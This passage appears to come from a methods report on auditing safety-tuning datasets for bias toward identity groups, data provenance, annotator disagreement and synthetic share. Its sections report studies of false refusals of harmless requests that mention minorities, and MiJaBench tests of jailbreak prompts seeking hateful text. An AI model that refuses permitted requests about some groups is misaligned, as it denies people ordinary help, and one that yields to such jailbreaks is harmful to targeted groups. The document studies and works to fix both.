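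The repair removed only some of the bias. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) compared two versions of the classifier behind Perspective, a toxicity-scoring service. The later version, which used the same kind of repair, had less bias around words such as "gay" and "lesbian" but still had some. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of such bias, in which classifiers rated "Some people are gay" toxic and "Some people are straight" non-toxic.

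If a developer used a classifier with this bias to select or label safety examples, the dataset would lose harmless requests about gay people, which teach a model to treat the word "gay" as ordinary.

The same imbalance can damage a model that writes text. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tried four ways of making GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, less toxic, all of which relied on comments that people had labeled toxic or non-toxic. They then measured the model's perplexity on harmless tweets. Perplexity rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. One method raised it by a factor of 2.1 on tweets in what they call White-Aligned English and by a factor of 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority identities.

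Xu and colleagues write that labelers mark so much text about minorities as toxic both because many toxic comments attack minorities and because labelers misjudge dialects they don't know. A developer who then trains only on the non-toxic comments will have few comments about minorities in the training data. GPT-2 had no training in refusing requests, so these results show how well it handled such text but aren't direct evidence about refusals.

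### The audit of the Helpful and Harmless dataset

*Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) counts identity terms in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, a safety-tuning dataset from 2022 that developers have used to train more than 200 models. The dataset has two parts, both made up of preference pairs. For the helpful part, about 73% of the data, crowdworkers asked a model for advice or assistance and picked the more helpful of two replies. For the harmless part, they tried to provoke harmful replies and marked the more harmful of the two, which made the other the preferred reply. The harmless part therefore contains most of the hostile requests.

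The auditors searched both parts for 50 identity terms taken from Dixon and colleagues. "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared in a larger share of requests in the harmless part than in the helpful part, while the reverse was true for "old", "young" and "American". This pattern could lead a model to associate some identity terms with refusal and others with ordinary help.

They also read about 4,200 of the preferred replies in the harmless part, a tenth of the total, and sorted them into three classes:

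| Class | Meaning | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | The model declined for safety reasons or explained why the subject was harmful | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful | The model failed to perform, for example by misunderstanding the request or repeating it | 44.5% |
| Harmful | The model did what the user asked or expressed harmful views, but the other reply was worse | 43.7% |

Developers would want a model to imitate only 11.8% of the preferred replies. The exact shares are uncertain, since a second reading of 400 conversations produced only moderate agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). But the overall distribution stayed about the same, and no plausible correction would turn that 11.8% into a majority. Counting refusals in preference data requires reading the replies, because a label such as "harmless" may only mean that one reply was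 less bad than another.

To see what models learn from the data, Chehbouni and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B, three small models with little or no earlier safety training. They trained each model separately on the helpful part of the dataset, on the full dataset, and on a filtered version that left out every example whose prompt contained any of the 50 identity terms. They tested the trained models on XSTest, a public collection of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts, and generated 25 replies to each prompt.

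| Model | Safe prompts refused: full data | Safe: filtered | Unsafe prompts refused: full data | Unsafe: filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 33.74% | 23.18% | 61.24% | 49.18% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 16.00% | 17.17% | 44.24% | 39.34% |
| OPT 2.7B | 25.95% | 21.41% | 62.54% | 59.30% |

The models trained only on the helpful part refused at most 1.4% of unsafe prompts. Adding the harmless part taught all three models to refuse unsafe prompts, but they also refused many safe ones. Removing the identity terms reduced false refusals in GPT-2 and OPT, but Pythia's rose by about one percentage point. All three models also refused fewer unsafe prompts, and GPT-2's refusal rate on these fell the most, by 12 percentage points.

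The auditors then put each of the 50 terms into the same set of prompts. GPT-2 trained on the full data refused 92% of safe prompts about African Americans and 88% of those about Hispanic people, compared with 30% for "young" and 20% for "older". When trained on the filtered data, it refused less often for nearly every term.

These gaps between groups are large, and every group got the same prompts. The refusal rates themselves are less reliable, because the auditors detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which also appear in replies that express confusion. GPT-2 used the word "sorry" in 20% of its outputs after training on the full data, compared with 0.1% after training on the helpful part alone. The safe prompts in the group test were also nonsense questions, along the lines of why gay people can't travel through time. "I'm sorry, I don't understand" is a reasonable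 reply to such a question, but the auditors' method counts it as a false refusal.

The larger problem is that the filtering reduced the amount of training data as well as the number of identity terms. It removed 6,724 of 160,800 training examples, about 4%. If many of those came from the harmless part, the models also had less training in refusing anything, which could explain why correct refusals fell too. Dixon and colleagues controlled for this by adding random passages to a control version. The equivalent control here would remove as many examples from each part as the filtering did, but at random, leaving the identity terms in place. The paper also gives only one result per model and dataset, so a change as small as Pythia's could be chance. The audit makes it plausible that identity terms in the data contributed to uneven refusals, but the retraining doesn't isolate their effect.

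### How many safety examples are too many

The amount of safety data can change how often a model refuses safe requests, even when the identity groups in the data stay the same. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added 100 to 2,000 safety examples, most of them refusals, to 20,000 general instructions. Adding 500 to 1,000 was enough to make LLaMA 7B, an early Meta model, much less harmful. At 2,000, about 9% of the mix, the model gave overcautious replies to more than half of 50 safe test prompts, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?".

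These numbers are mostly of historical interest because current developers use far more data, train in several stages and often include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Bianchi and colleagues did not record which groups their hateful instructions targeted, and only ten of the 50 safe prompts concerned a real group. So their experiment can't show whether false refusals increased more for some groups than for others.

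In one study, models trained on safety examples phrased as questions complied with unsafe instructions more often than models trained on safety examples phrased as instructions. A model might therefore be more likely to follow an instruction to write something hateful about a group if that group appears only in questions. Nobody can check for this if the developer reports only the total number of examples per group.

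A later retraining experiment suggests that a model can become overcautious without refusal examples. *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses* (2024) compared the recipe of Bianchi and colleagues with one that uses unsafe examples and a different training objective. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same trend towards refusing too much under both recipes. The paper concludes that refusal examples are not the cause, which goes too far because they could still be one cause among several. The result is a reason for anyone counting groups to include every harmful example that mentions a group, whether or not the reply is a refusal.

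### MiJaBench and groups with little protection

A group could be poorly protected if safety training data contains too few examples of attacks on it. Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Not Universal*, built MiJaBench, a test of 43,961 English and Portuguese prompts, each designed to get a model to produce hateful text about one of 16 minority groups despite its safeguards. They sent the prompts to 14 models. Three models, including one of the 14, judged the replies by majority vote, and their verdicts agreed with human labels about 90% of the time. The table gives the share of English attacks that the larger models resisted, calculated from the published averages and each group's difference from them.

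| Model | All groups | Black people | People with physical disabilities | People with mental disabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 58% | 75% | 38% | 39% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47% | 67% | 40% | 37% |
| GPT-4o mini | 28% | 54% | 16% | 12% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 24% | 42% | 10% | 11% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 16% | 31% | 8% | 7% |

GPT-4o mini had the widest gap, at 42 percentage points. Averaged over all 14 models, resistance was 12 points above the mean for Black people and 8 points below it for each disability group. Al Hasan and Biswas's figures depended largely on one weak model, so these averages are much better evidence that models give disabled people less protection.

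The comparison still has a problem, because Brito and colleagues built the English prompts from different hateful statements in ToxiGen for each group. They balanced the number of prompts and the types of attack, but the statements about disabled people might be subtler than those about Black people, and so harder for a model to recognize. Paired prompts that differ only in the group they name would rule this out.

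The gap between the best-protected and worst-protected groups was wider in larger models. It was 8 points in Gemma 3 1B and 32 in Gemma 3 27B, about 1 point in Qwen 3 1.7B and 24 in Qwen 3 32B, and 22 points in Llama 3.2 1B and 34 in Llama 3.3 70B. Some of the difference was unavoidable, because Qwen 3 1.7B resisted only 2% of attacks on any group, which left almost no room for a gap. The larger Qwen and Gemma models protected disabled people slightly better than the small ones did, and Black people far better. The two Llama models come from different releases, so size isn't the only difference between them.

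Brito and colleagues blame training data centered on the United States, where public debate pays more attention to some groups than to others. Two of their results fit this explanation. Models protected Mexicans better than Chinese people, although both are frequent targets of xenophobia, and gaps between groups were smaller in Portuguese than in English. But the researchers inferred this explanation from the models' behaviour and did not inspect the data. The gaps could be smaller in Portuguese because those prompts came from a different source and covered a different set of groups. Which groups models protect best may also depend on the kind of request, since Khorramrouz and Levy found that GPT-4o refused plain attacks on Chinese people more often than attacks on most other nationalities.

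A retraining experiment in the same paper makes it harder to predict a group's protection from how often it appears in the data. The researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on preference pairs, with a refusal by Gemini as the better reply and the model's own harmful output as the worse one. They left out every example about Native Americans, yet the model's resistance to attacks on Native Americans rose from 32% to 73%. In a parallel test that left out one type of attack, resistance to that type rose from 6% to 39%.

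A group can therefore gain protection from examples about other groups, and a count of zero doesn't mean a model will comply with requests to attack that group. It is less clear how much the model learned about hatred in general. MiJaBench has no harmless prompts, as its creators acknowledge, so the model may have become more likely to refuse anything that resembled the training requests. If so, it might also refuse ordinary questions about Native Americans.

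### Building the table

A developer should choose the groups before looking at the data. The list should include every group in the paired test, so that the counts can be compared with the refusal rates. It also needs majority groups such as men, Christians and Americans, so that readers can tell whether a high share of refusals is specific to minorities or common to every group in the dataset.

The next step is to find the mentions, starting with a list of terms. *ROBBIE* (Esiobu, Tan and colleagues, 2023), a study of bias in language models, used a list of more than 700. It also supplemented term lists by searching for words with similar meanings, using numerical representations that place related words close together. This finds synonyms that people forget, but it can also mix different groups together. In the paper's example, a search starting from "gay" also returns "lesbian" and "trans",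 so someone has to check the expanded list before using it to count mentions of gay men.

Searching for words alone misses some mentions, so the developer should also have a person or a model read the examples for meaning, then check a sample of those marked as mentioning no group. Suppose 20,000 examples are marked this way and 6 of a random 200 do mention a group. That is 3% of the sample, which suggests that about 600 of the 20,000 are marked wrongly. Reporting this estimate helps readers judge how accurate the table is.

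Each mention then needs two more labels, one for whether the request was harmful and one for whether the reply refused it. These must be judged separately, since if the developer calls a request harmful because the reply refused it, no false refusals will appear in the table. Relying on a toxicity classifier is also risky, because a classifier that rates "Some people are gay" as toxic would label harmless requests about gay people as harmful. People who can't see the replies should check a sample of the request labels for every group.

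In an invented dataset, groups A and B each appear 400 times. A appears in 380 refused requests and 20 answered ones, while B appears in 200 of each.

| Group | Harmful, refused | Harmful, answered | Harmless, refused | Harmless, answered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 370 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 400 |
| B | 190 | 40 | 10 | 160 | 400 |

Suppose a safety dataset has equal numbers of requests naming groups A and B, and its replies refuse 95% of those naming A but only half of those naming B. A count of mentions would show the two groups as equally represented. Yet a model could match 95% of the replies about A by refusing every request that names A. The same rule would be right only half the time for B, so B's name doesn't help predict a refusal, and the model has to use the rest of the request.

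The full table shows two more problems. In the data, 10 of the 30 harmless requests about A are paired with refusals, compared with 10 of 170 about B, which teaches false refusal directly. Another 40 of the 230 harmful requests about B are paired with answers, which teaches harmful compliance. Someone who counted only refused and answered requests would miss both errors and take B's even split as a sign of good balance. A real table would also need columns for partial refusals.

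To fix A's imbalance, the developer could first replace the 10 false refusals with answers, leaving 370 refused requests and 30 answered ones. Adding 340 harmless requests with ordinary answers would then make the counts equal. The new requests should resemble the harmful ones in length and form, for the same reason that Dixon and colleagues matched their passages by length. Deleting 340 refusals would also balance the counts, but the model might then answer some requests it should refuse.

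The right target is sometimes the dataset's overall rate rather than an even split. Dixon and colleagues aimed for comments containing each identity term to be toxic at the same rate as comments in their whole dataset, so that no term would predict toxicity better than chance. The equivalent for safety data is to compare the share of refusals among examples that mention each group with the share across all examples.

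The developer should also count mentions in the rest of the supervised data. Suppose that data contains 7,600 ordinary requests mentioning A and only 100 mentioning B, all answered. Across all the supervised data, refusals then follow 380 of 8,000 mentions of A, or about 5%, and 200 of 500 mentions of B, or 40%. B looked safer in the safety data alone, but its name is now the better predictor of refusal. Ordinary requests may do less to weaken the link between a group's name and refusal if they look nothing like the harmful ones, so both the safety-data table and the combined table are worth publishing. If training repeats some examples more often than others, the counts should reflect that.

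For preference pairs, the developer needs to count outcomes for both the better and the worse reply. For reinforcement learning, the developer can count the requests that mention each group and compare the grader's average scores for refusals and answers. If the grader scores refusals higher when a request mentions Muslims, balancing the number of requests across groups won't prevent uneven training.

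Developers should keep small cells in the table and report them as counts. A refusal share of 75% means little if it describes three examples out of four, and readers can't see that without the counts. Rare groups should also stay separate, because Brito and colleagues found that broad categories like "other" or "identity hate" hide the groups with the least protection. Zeros belong in the table too, because a group with no harmless examples may need some.

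Even a complete table only suggests a cause. To test it, the developer can train one version of the model on the original data, one with the added harmless examples about group A, and one with the same number of harmless examples that mention no group. If false refusals about A fall much further in the second version than in the third, the new mentions of A probably made the difference. Each version needs several training runs to distinguish an effect from random variation. Chehbouni and colleagues needed about four hours on four high-end chips for each run with their small models, so testing a small model is practical even if repeating the full training isn't.

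### Where counts go wrong

Some identity terms have other meanings. Dixon and colleagues single out "black" and "white", which people use in many contexts unrelated to race. Requests about black coffee would inflate the count of answered requests that mention Black people, although they teach the model little about how to treat people. The developer can have someone read a sample of matches for each ambiguous term and reduce the count accordingly.

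Reclaimed words cause the opposite problem. "Queer" was five times as common in the toxic Wikipedia comments as in comments overall, but many people use it to describe themselves. If labelers always treat it as a slur, they may label a request for help with a queer book club as harmful. It helps to record whether the word is used as an insult, a self-description or a neutral reference, and to have people who describe themselves with the word check the labels.

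Counting identity terms misses dialect, since a person can write in African American English without mentioning race. A developer could therefore have balanced counts for the word "Black" and still have very few answered requests in the dialect. Xu and colleagues found that before detoxification, GPT-2 was about three times worse, in perplexity, at predicting tweets in this dialect than their equivalents in White-Aligned English, and almost 400 times worse under the strongest setting of one detoxification method. Haq and Saldías found that dialect and stated identity can affect refusals in opposite directions, so the two need separate rows. Software that guesses a writer's dialect makes mistakes, so readers who know the dialect should check its output.

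Many hateful requests imply a group without naming it. A request might complain about "people who come here and won't eat pork", which could mean Muslims or Jews, and a term list would miss it. Annotators who read for meaning catch more of these requests, but even careful annotators may disagree about the target. The developer can count implied mentions separately from explicit ones to show how much the totals depend on interpretation.

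Counting combinations of groups quickly leaves few examples of each. The 21 nationalities and five genders in the study by Khorramrouz and Levy make 105 pairs. If 4,000 safety examples each mentioned one pair and were spread evenly, each pair would have about 38 examples, which would then have to be divided by request and outcome. Real data would be much more uneven. Brito and colleagues treat each group as uniform and acknowledge that this misses the combined bias that Black women, for example, may face. A developer could publish the combinations that have more than a stated minimum number of examples, along with any that had unusual refusal rates in testing, even if they are rare in the data.

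The categories are open to dispute. Khorramrouz and Levy count Jews as a religious group, while Brito and colleagues list them under race, ethnicity and nationality. MiJaBench also has separate categories for Latinos and Mexicans, and for Asians and Chinese people. If a request about a Mexican person counts toward both Latinos and Mexicans, the group totals will exceed the number of examples. Two honest developers could publish quite different tables from the same data, so each table needs to include its list of terms and the rules for assigning them to groups.

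## Recording who and what the safety data came from

A table of groups and outcomes shows how often requests mentioning each group were refused or answered, but not why. Suppose Muslims appear in 380 refused requests and 20 answered ones. The developer may have drawn on a collection of anti-Muslim posts, or labelers may have marked harmless questions about Islam as harmful. The developer could correct a skewed collection by adding examples from other sources, but would need clearer instructions or different labelers to fix bad labels. To find out which problem it has, the developer needs to know where the examples came from and who judged them.

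### Where safety examples come from

Developers often pay people to provoke a model into harmful replies, and what these workers write depends heavily on their instructions. Anthropic gave the workers behind its Helpful and Harmless dataset no definition of harm, and Chehbouni and colleagues found requests in it on topics ranging from alphabet soup to violent crime. The record should include the instructions and the model under attack. It should also include the number of examples each person wrote, because a few prolific workers can dominate a dataset. In the preference dataset described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), the median annotator completed 26 conversations and the busiest completed 249.

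Some teams then drop the prompts that a particular model handles easily. In *TukaBench*, Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) had people in Nigeria write prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, and dropped any that GPT-5.2 trivially refused. This makes the test harder. But training data chosen this way would contain few plain attacks, and would probably lose the most examples about the groups that GPT-5.2 protects best.

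Experts can supply requests that other workers wouldn't think of. Google's Amplify Initiative collected 8,091 queries from 155 people in six African countries, including health workers, lawyers and religious leaders. In *UbuntuGuard*, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) used some of the English queries as starting points for a test of safety filters, but models wrote the test's policies and conversations. A record should therefore state each expert's field and country, and which parts the experts wrote. Experts tend to write about the problems of their own profession, so a dataset written by doctors may contain little religious hatred. Experts may also disagree with each other. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports that board-certified psychiatrists reached no reliable consensus on whether a model's replies were therapeutically appropriate.

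Logs of real conversations, such as the WildChat requests in Olmo 3's training data, show how people phrase things when nobody has asked them to attack a model, but they overrepresent the people who use that service. Users may also stop asking about subjects that a chatbot refuses to discuss, which can leave gaps in its logs. The record should include the name of the service, the dates, users' countries and languages where the developer knows them, and a description of any filtering, since toxicity filters can be biased against some groups.

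Hate-speech collections contain words that hostile people actually use, but the search method affects which posts are included. For *AfriHate*, Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2025) gathered tweets in 15 African languages, largely by searching for hateful, abusive or controversial words. Most of the Hausa tweets in a pilot sample were neutral, because some keywords change meaning between regions. "Aboki", for example, means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south. The researchers then had annotators pick out tweets that looked hateful or abusive before the main labeling. About 40% of the final Hausa tweets are hateful or abusive, but because of this selection, that figure doesn't measure how common abuse is on Twitter. A keyword search also misses attacks that use none of the keywords. A record therefore needs to include the keyword list, the platform, the dates,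 any preselection, and who or what turned the posts into requests.

A developer who licenses or buys a dataset inherits the supplier's choices and may never learn what they were. The supplier may also sell the same examples to several developers, whose models would then have the same errors. The record should give the supplier, version, license, number of examples received and whatever the supplier will disclose about its own sources.

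Other examples start from a policy, and a person or a model writes requests to fit each of its categories. In *AfriGuard*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) used ten safety categories to generate scenarios set in particular African countries, then had a model write two safe and two unsafe prompts for each. A group named in a scenario can therefore appear in harmless requests as well as harmful ones. But a harm that the policy omits will get no examples. The researchers chose Grok 3 partly because other models sometimes refused to write sensitive scenarios, and some prompts are still missing because of refusals. If the writing model refuses more often when a request mentions certain groups, the dataset will have fewer examples about them. The record should include the policy version, the author of each part and the number of refused attempts for each group.

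### Who judged the examples

People often disagree about whether a reply is harmful, and some of the disagreement is between demographic groups. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a model's replies to prompts about gender. Men rated the replies as 18% less toxic and 20.9% less stereotypically biased than women did. The study's type of regression usually estimates odds, so the 18% probably refers to the odds of a higher toxicity rating. Black participants rated the replies 44% higher for emotional awareness than White participants did.

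People in the same group also disagreed often. Within each group, Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement read like kappa, was between 0.33 and 0.44 for toxicity ratings.

These differences carried over into models. Ali and colleagues tuned seven models of up to 14 billion parameters and found that those trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. How the researchers combined the ratings made a bigger difference. Compared with no tuning, keeping every rating lowered toxicity by 0.242, while using the majority vote lowered it by 0.158. Keeping every rating also provides more training data, but that probably doesn't explain its advantage over the majority vote, because averaging leaves one rating per reply and still lowered toxicity by 0.229. Developers should keep the individual ratings and record how they combined them.

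Raters' countries also matter. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) groups countries into cultural zones using a worldwide values survey. In six datasets, a rater's zone helped predict safety ratings even after the researchers accounted for standard demographics such as age and gender. The researchers estimate that about 10% of items would pass as safe without raters from the cultures that consider them unsafe.

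Zone had a modest effect on individual ratings, accounting on average for about 5% of the variation between raters, roughly as much as demographics did. If readers knew raters' backgrounds, they couldn't predict the raters' judgments, but they could see whose judgments are missing. Saakyan and colleagues also found that language models don't reliably stand in for raters from different cultures, so developers can't use models to supply the missing judgments.

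A developer who records only one fact about a rater's location should choose country of birth or country of longest residence. Saakyan and colleagues prefer these to current residence, because a rater may have moved recently, and to nationality, because raters with several nationalities may report the one that earns them the most on a crowdwork platform. They screened 1,062 search results and found only eight datasets that reported both demographics and geography, although many of the results were probably not rating datasets.

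Raters may also disagree because they misunderstood the task. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) analyzed the labels that 123 people gave to 350 conversations in DICES, a public safety dataset. The task was to judge the model's reply, but some people marked a conversation unsafe because of what the user had said. If a developer trained on labels like these, a correct refusal of an anti-Muslim request would count as unsafe. Other raters objected when the model changed the subject instead of rejecting a harmful remark, and the policy didn't make clear whether that was acceptable. Better training can fix misunderstandings and a clearer policy can settle ambiguous cases, but when people's values differ, the developer has to decide whose judgment to follow. A majority vote hides which of these problems caused the disagreement.

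The instructions also affect how to read an agreement figure. Annotators in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* were told to follow their own opinions, so disagreement was to be expected. The same level of disagreement among people applying a written policy would suggest that the policy is unclear or that the annotators need more training.

In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a model to extract information about 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on language processing. The papers frequently reported how annotators were recruited and how much data was labeled, but often left out the annotators' training, language proficiency, pay and demographics, and the level of agreement between them.

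*GENDIS* (2026), a dataset of YouTube comments about gender, gives a full account of its annotators in a few paragraphs, covering their nationality, gender, age, education and pay. It had three annotators each from India, Kenya and Nigeria, and warns that panels this small can't show whether a demographic trait caused a disagreement. Small panels are also a privacy risk, since a few traits may be enough to identify someone in a team of three. Developers may need to keep the full record private and publish broader categories.

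### An audit of datasets in Hausa, Swahili and French

Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, examined how well 20 datasets document their data in Hausa, Swahili and French. They chose these languages to represent those with little, moderate and plentiful data. They assessed each language slice (the part of a dataset in one language) separately because a dataset advertised as covering 14 languages may treat them very differently. There were 25 slices: seven in Hausa, ten in Swahili and eight in French. The 20 datasets include NaijaOffens, a Hausa dataset, although the auditors say elsewhere that it was dropped because its creators never released it.

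For each slice, an auditor filled in a 31-field form covering how the creators produced the text, the direction of any translation, who annotated it, whether native speakers reviewed it, annotator agreement, harm categories, license and size. The auditors checked claims against the paper's methods section, then the repository or dataset card, then the released files. Only one person assessed each slice, and the team didn't measure agreement between auditors, which it acknowledges as a weakness.

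#### Translated text with a native label

The audit found that some text reputed to be natively written was machine-translated. Akinode and colleagues call part of TukaBench "African-authored". Africans did write the original prompts, but in English. Software translated them into Hausa and six other languages, and native speakers then corrected and adapted the results. UbuntuGuard's expert queries were also written in English, and Google Translate produced the African-language versions of the policies and conversations. Both papers explain this in their methods sections, so the misleading impression comes from labels and summaries. AfriGuard, a newer dataset, also uses machine-translated English text, which native speakers then checked.

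The distinction matters because translated text tends to express hostility the way English speakers do. Translating an English insult is unlikely to produce "aboki", which can be used as an insult but ordinarily means "friend". Native speakers who correct a translation can make it fluent and still not add the insults that were missing from the English.

#### Missing agreement figures

Only six of the 25 slices had a published figure for annotator agreement in that language. The two for Hausa were 0.66 and 0.75, the one for French was about 0.47, and the three for Swahili ranged from 0.13 to 0.55. The lowest is for the Kenyan part of XtremeSpeech, whose creators recruited local fact-checkers and documented their work carefully. Onuoha and colleagues suggest that its categories (derogatory, exclusionary and dangerous) didn't match distinctions the annotators would naturally draw. This is plausible,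 but agreement could also be that low because annotators misread the instructions or held different values.

The agreement figures aren't strictly comparable. AfriHate's 0.75 for Hausa comes from a version of kappa that tends to be higher when one category dominates, and about 60% of its Hausa tweets are neutral. A record should therefore name the statistic as well as the value. Some creators have a good reason for giving no figure, since measuring agreement exposes more people to abusive text.

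#### Harms with no native examples

The auditors then checked which harms had examples that someone originally wrote in each language.

| Harm | Hausa | Swahili | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Native | Native | Native |
| Harassment | Native | Native | Native |
| Self-harm | None | Adapted translation | Native |
| Sexual content | Translation | Adapted translation | Native |
| Extremism | None | Native, in part | Translation |
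| Misinformation | Translated or synthetic | Native | Translation |

Hausa and Swahili have no native examples of self-harm or sexual content, which people often discuss indirectly. Swahili has native examples of misinformation from a project on election tweets, while French has none. Coverage therefore depends on local priorities as well as on how much data a language has. All three languages have native examples of hate speech, but nearly all of the native Hausa and Swahili text comes from Twitter.

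#### One process, two languages

UbuntuGuard allows a more direct comparison because it put Hausa and Swahili through the same process. Abdullahi and colleagues had a model score each translation out of 100. They set the pass mark at 70 after four native speakers, each of a different language, had read 20 translated pairs.

| | Hausa | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, conversations | 93.31 | 96.99 |
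| Average score, safety policies | 66.37 | 93.30 |
| Test pairs before filtering | 468 | 435 |
| Test pairs after filtering | 278 | 435 |

Onuoha and colleagues conclude that equal treatment produced unequal quality, and that the substandard Hausa text stayed in the release. The second claim needs qualifying because the averages describe the text before filtering. Abdullahi and colleagues discarded every test pair in which the policy or the conversation scored below 70, which removed 190 Hausa pairs and no Swahili ones. But they didn't score the training portion because of the cost. If its 1,656 Hausa entries would fail at the same rate as the test pairs, about 670 of them are below the pass mark.

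The comparison is also less controlled than the audit suggests. The Hausa text came from Nigerian queries and the Swahili text from Kenyan ones, so the software translated different material. Policies in Igbo and Yoruba, the other two Nigerian languages, averaged 42.62 and 54.32, while those in Ewe, from Ghana, averaged 95.33. Ewe has far fewer speakers than Hausa and probably less text for training translation software, so a shortage of data is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

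#### Releases that don't match the paper

Missing files can change what kind of dataset a developer gets. Akinode and colleagues describe 986 Hausa prompts, but the auditors found only 300 in the public release. The missing 686 were based on prompts by people in Nigeria. The other 300 all came from an existing English benchmark, and only a third of them were adapted to African settings.

### When several datasets share one source

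Datasets with different names can contain the same text. Muhammad and colleagues built the Swahili part of AfriHate by relabeling tweets from three earlier datasets, on sentiment, misinformation and hate speech. A separate dataset of political hate speech merges the same three into 101,014 items. Adding up the sizes of these datasets would count some tweets several times.

Anyone who reuses a dataset also inherits its creators' decisions. The auditors note that the creators of one sentiment dataset deleted offensive posts while collecting it, so it lacks some of the most relevant examples for studying abuse.

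Overlap of this kind is common in training data generally. In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) traced 83 datasets on general subjects, mathematics, code and science to a network of 430 datasets with 971 links. In 17 of the 83, more than 1% of the examples were duplicates, and in one of these, open-instruct-v1, 46.48% were. These figures include only exact matches, so counting translated or reworded copies would raise them.

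An invented example shows how a list of sources can mislead. A developer reports five sources of safety examples:

| Source | Examples | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Forum Posts | 6,000 | Posts found on a forum by keyword search |
| Relabeled Posts | 4,000 | 4,000 of the Forum Posts, with new labels |
| Combined Posts | 10,000 | All of Forum Posts and Relabeled Posts |
| Translated Posts | 2,000 | 2,000 of the Relabeled Posts, machine-translated |
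| Worker Requests | 1,000 | Requests written by paid workers |

The 23,000 examples listed under five sources come from only two independent sources, the forum and the workers, and contain 7,000 separate texts. Each translated post appears five times, twice in Combined Posts and once in each of the other three forum datasets. If 300 of the translated posts attack Muslims, they become 1,500 examples.

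The table of groups and outcomes should count all 1,500, but the record should also show that they come from 300 posts, since a reader might otherwise assume the wording is more varied than it is. Some posts may also have conflicting labels, if the second team of labelers disagreed with the first. If the keyword search missed attacks on disabled people, all four forum datasets will lack them, so comparing the datasets with each other won't reveal the gap.

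To prevent this, Onuoha and colleagues recommend a table showing which earlier dataset each part of a merged dataset came from. They also want creators to report the size, format and creation method of every language slice, and to give an agreement figure for each or explain why there isn't one. Before publishing, creators should check that any claim about who wrote the text matches their methods section and that the released files match the paper.

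Developers can apply this advice to safety data by giving each combination of source and language its own row. The row for Translated Posts might read: "2,000 posts from an English-language forum, found by keyword search; relabeled by three people in Kenya; machine-translated into Swahili; one native speaker checked 100; agreement not measured." If the creators of an earlier dataset never disclosed where its text came from, the developer should write "unknown", because readers can't tell from the dataset's name alone who wrote the examples.

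## Working out and reporting the synthetic share

In the last example, a person wrote each forum post, software translated it into Swahili, three people labeled it, and a model may have written the refusal paired with it in training. Whether the resulting training example is synthetic depends on which of these parts is meant. A developer who reports that 60% of its safety data is synthetic therefore has to say which part the figure describes and what it counts, because one dataset can yield very different percentages.

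### Parts of an example that a model can produce

A model can write a request, reply or label from scratch, or it can rework something a person wrote by translating it, paraphrasing it or swapping the group it names. *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law* (Cofone, Strandburg and Tilmes, 2026) sorts synthetic data by how they relate to data collected from the world. Transformed data are collected data that someone has altered while preserving certain statistical properties. Augmented data fill gaps in a collected dataset, and simulated data rest almost entirely on their makers' assumptions.

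Safety data fit this scheme only roughly. A translated post is closest to transformed data. Harmless requests about Muslims, added because a collection had too few, are augmented data, and requests that a model writes from a policy are simulated data.

Cofone and colleagues argue that the risks of synthetic data depend at least as much on the assumptions behind it as on how closely it follows collected data. A developer who translates an English post into Swahili assumes that a Swahili speaker would still use the insult in it, while one who uses requests written from a policy assumes that whoever wrote the policy thought of the attacks people really make. A plain "synthetic" label doesn't distinguish these cases, so it helps to sort each part of the data into text by a person, text by a person that a model altered, and text by a model.

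### One dataset, several percentages

Suppose a developer has 10,000 safety examples:

| Examples | Who wrote the request | Who wrote the reply |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Person | Person |
| 5,000 | Person | Model |
| 3,000 | Model | Model |

Models wrote 3,000 of the 10,000 requests and 8,000 of the 10,000 replies, so the synthetic share is 30% if measured by requests and 80% if measured by replies. Both figures are correct, so a developer can quote whichever one it prefers.

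Counting reply tokens gives a third figure. This is a better measure of what the model learns to imitate, because supervised tuning usually trains it to predict only the reply. If the 8,000 model-written replies average 300 tokens and the 2,000 human-written ones average 100, models wrote 2.4 million tokens and people wrote 200,000. The synthetic share is then 2.4 million ÷ 2.6 million, or about 92%.

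Developers can also use some examples more often than others. If this one trains on the human replies four times and on the rest once, the 2,000 human replies count as 8,000. The synthetic share falls to 50% of the replies used in training, or 75% of the reply tokens. All of these figures come from the same formula:

synthetic share = Σ wᵢsᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢ

Here sᵢ is 1 if a model produced the relevant part of example i and 0 if a person did. The weight wᵢ is 1 when counting examples and the length of that part in tokens when counting tokens. To calculate the share by training weight, the developer multiplies either value of wᵢ by the number of times the example appears in training.

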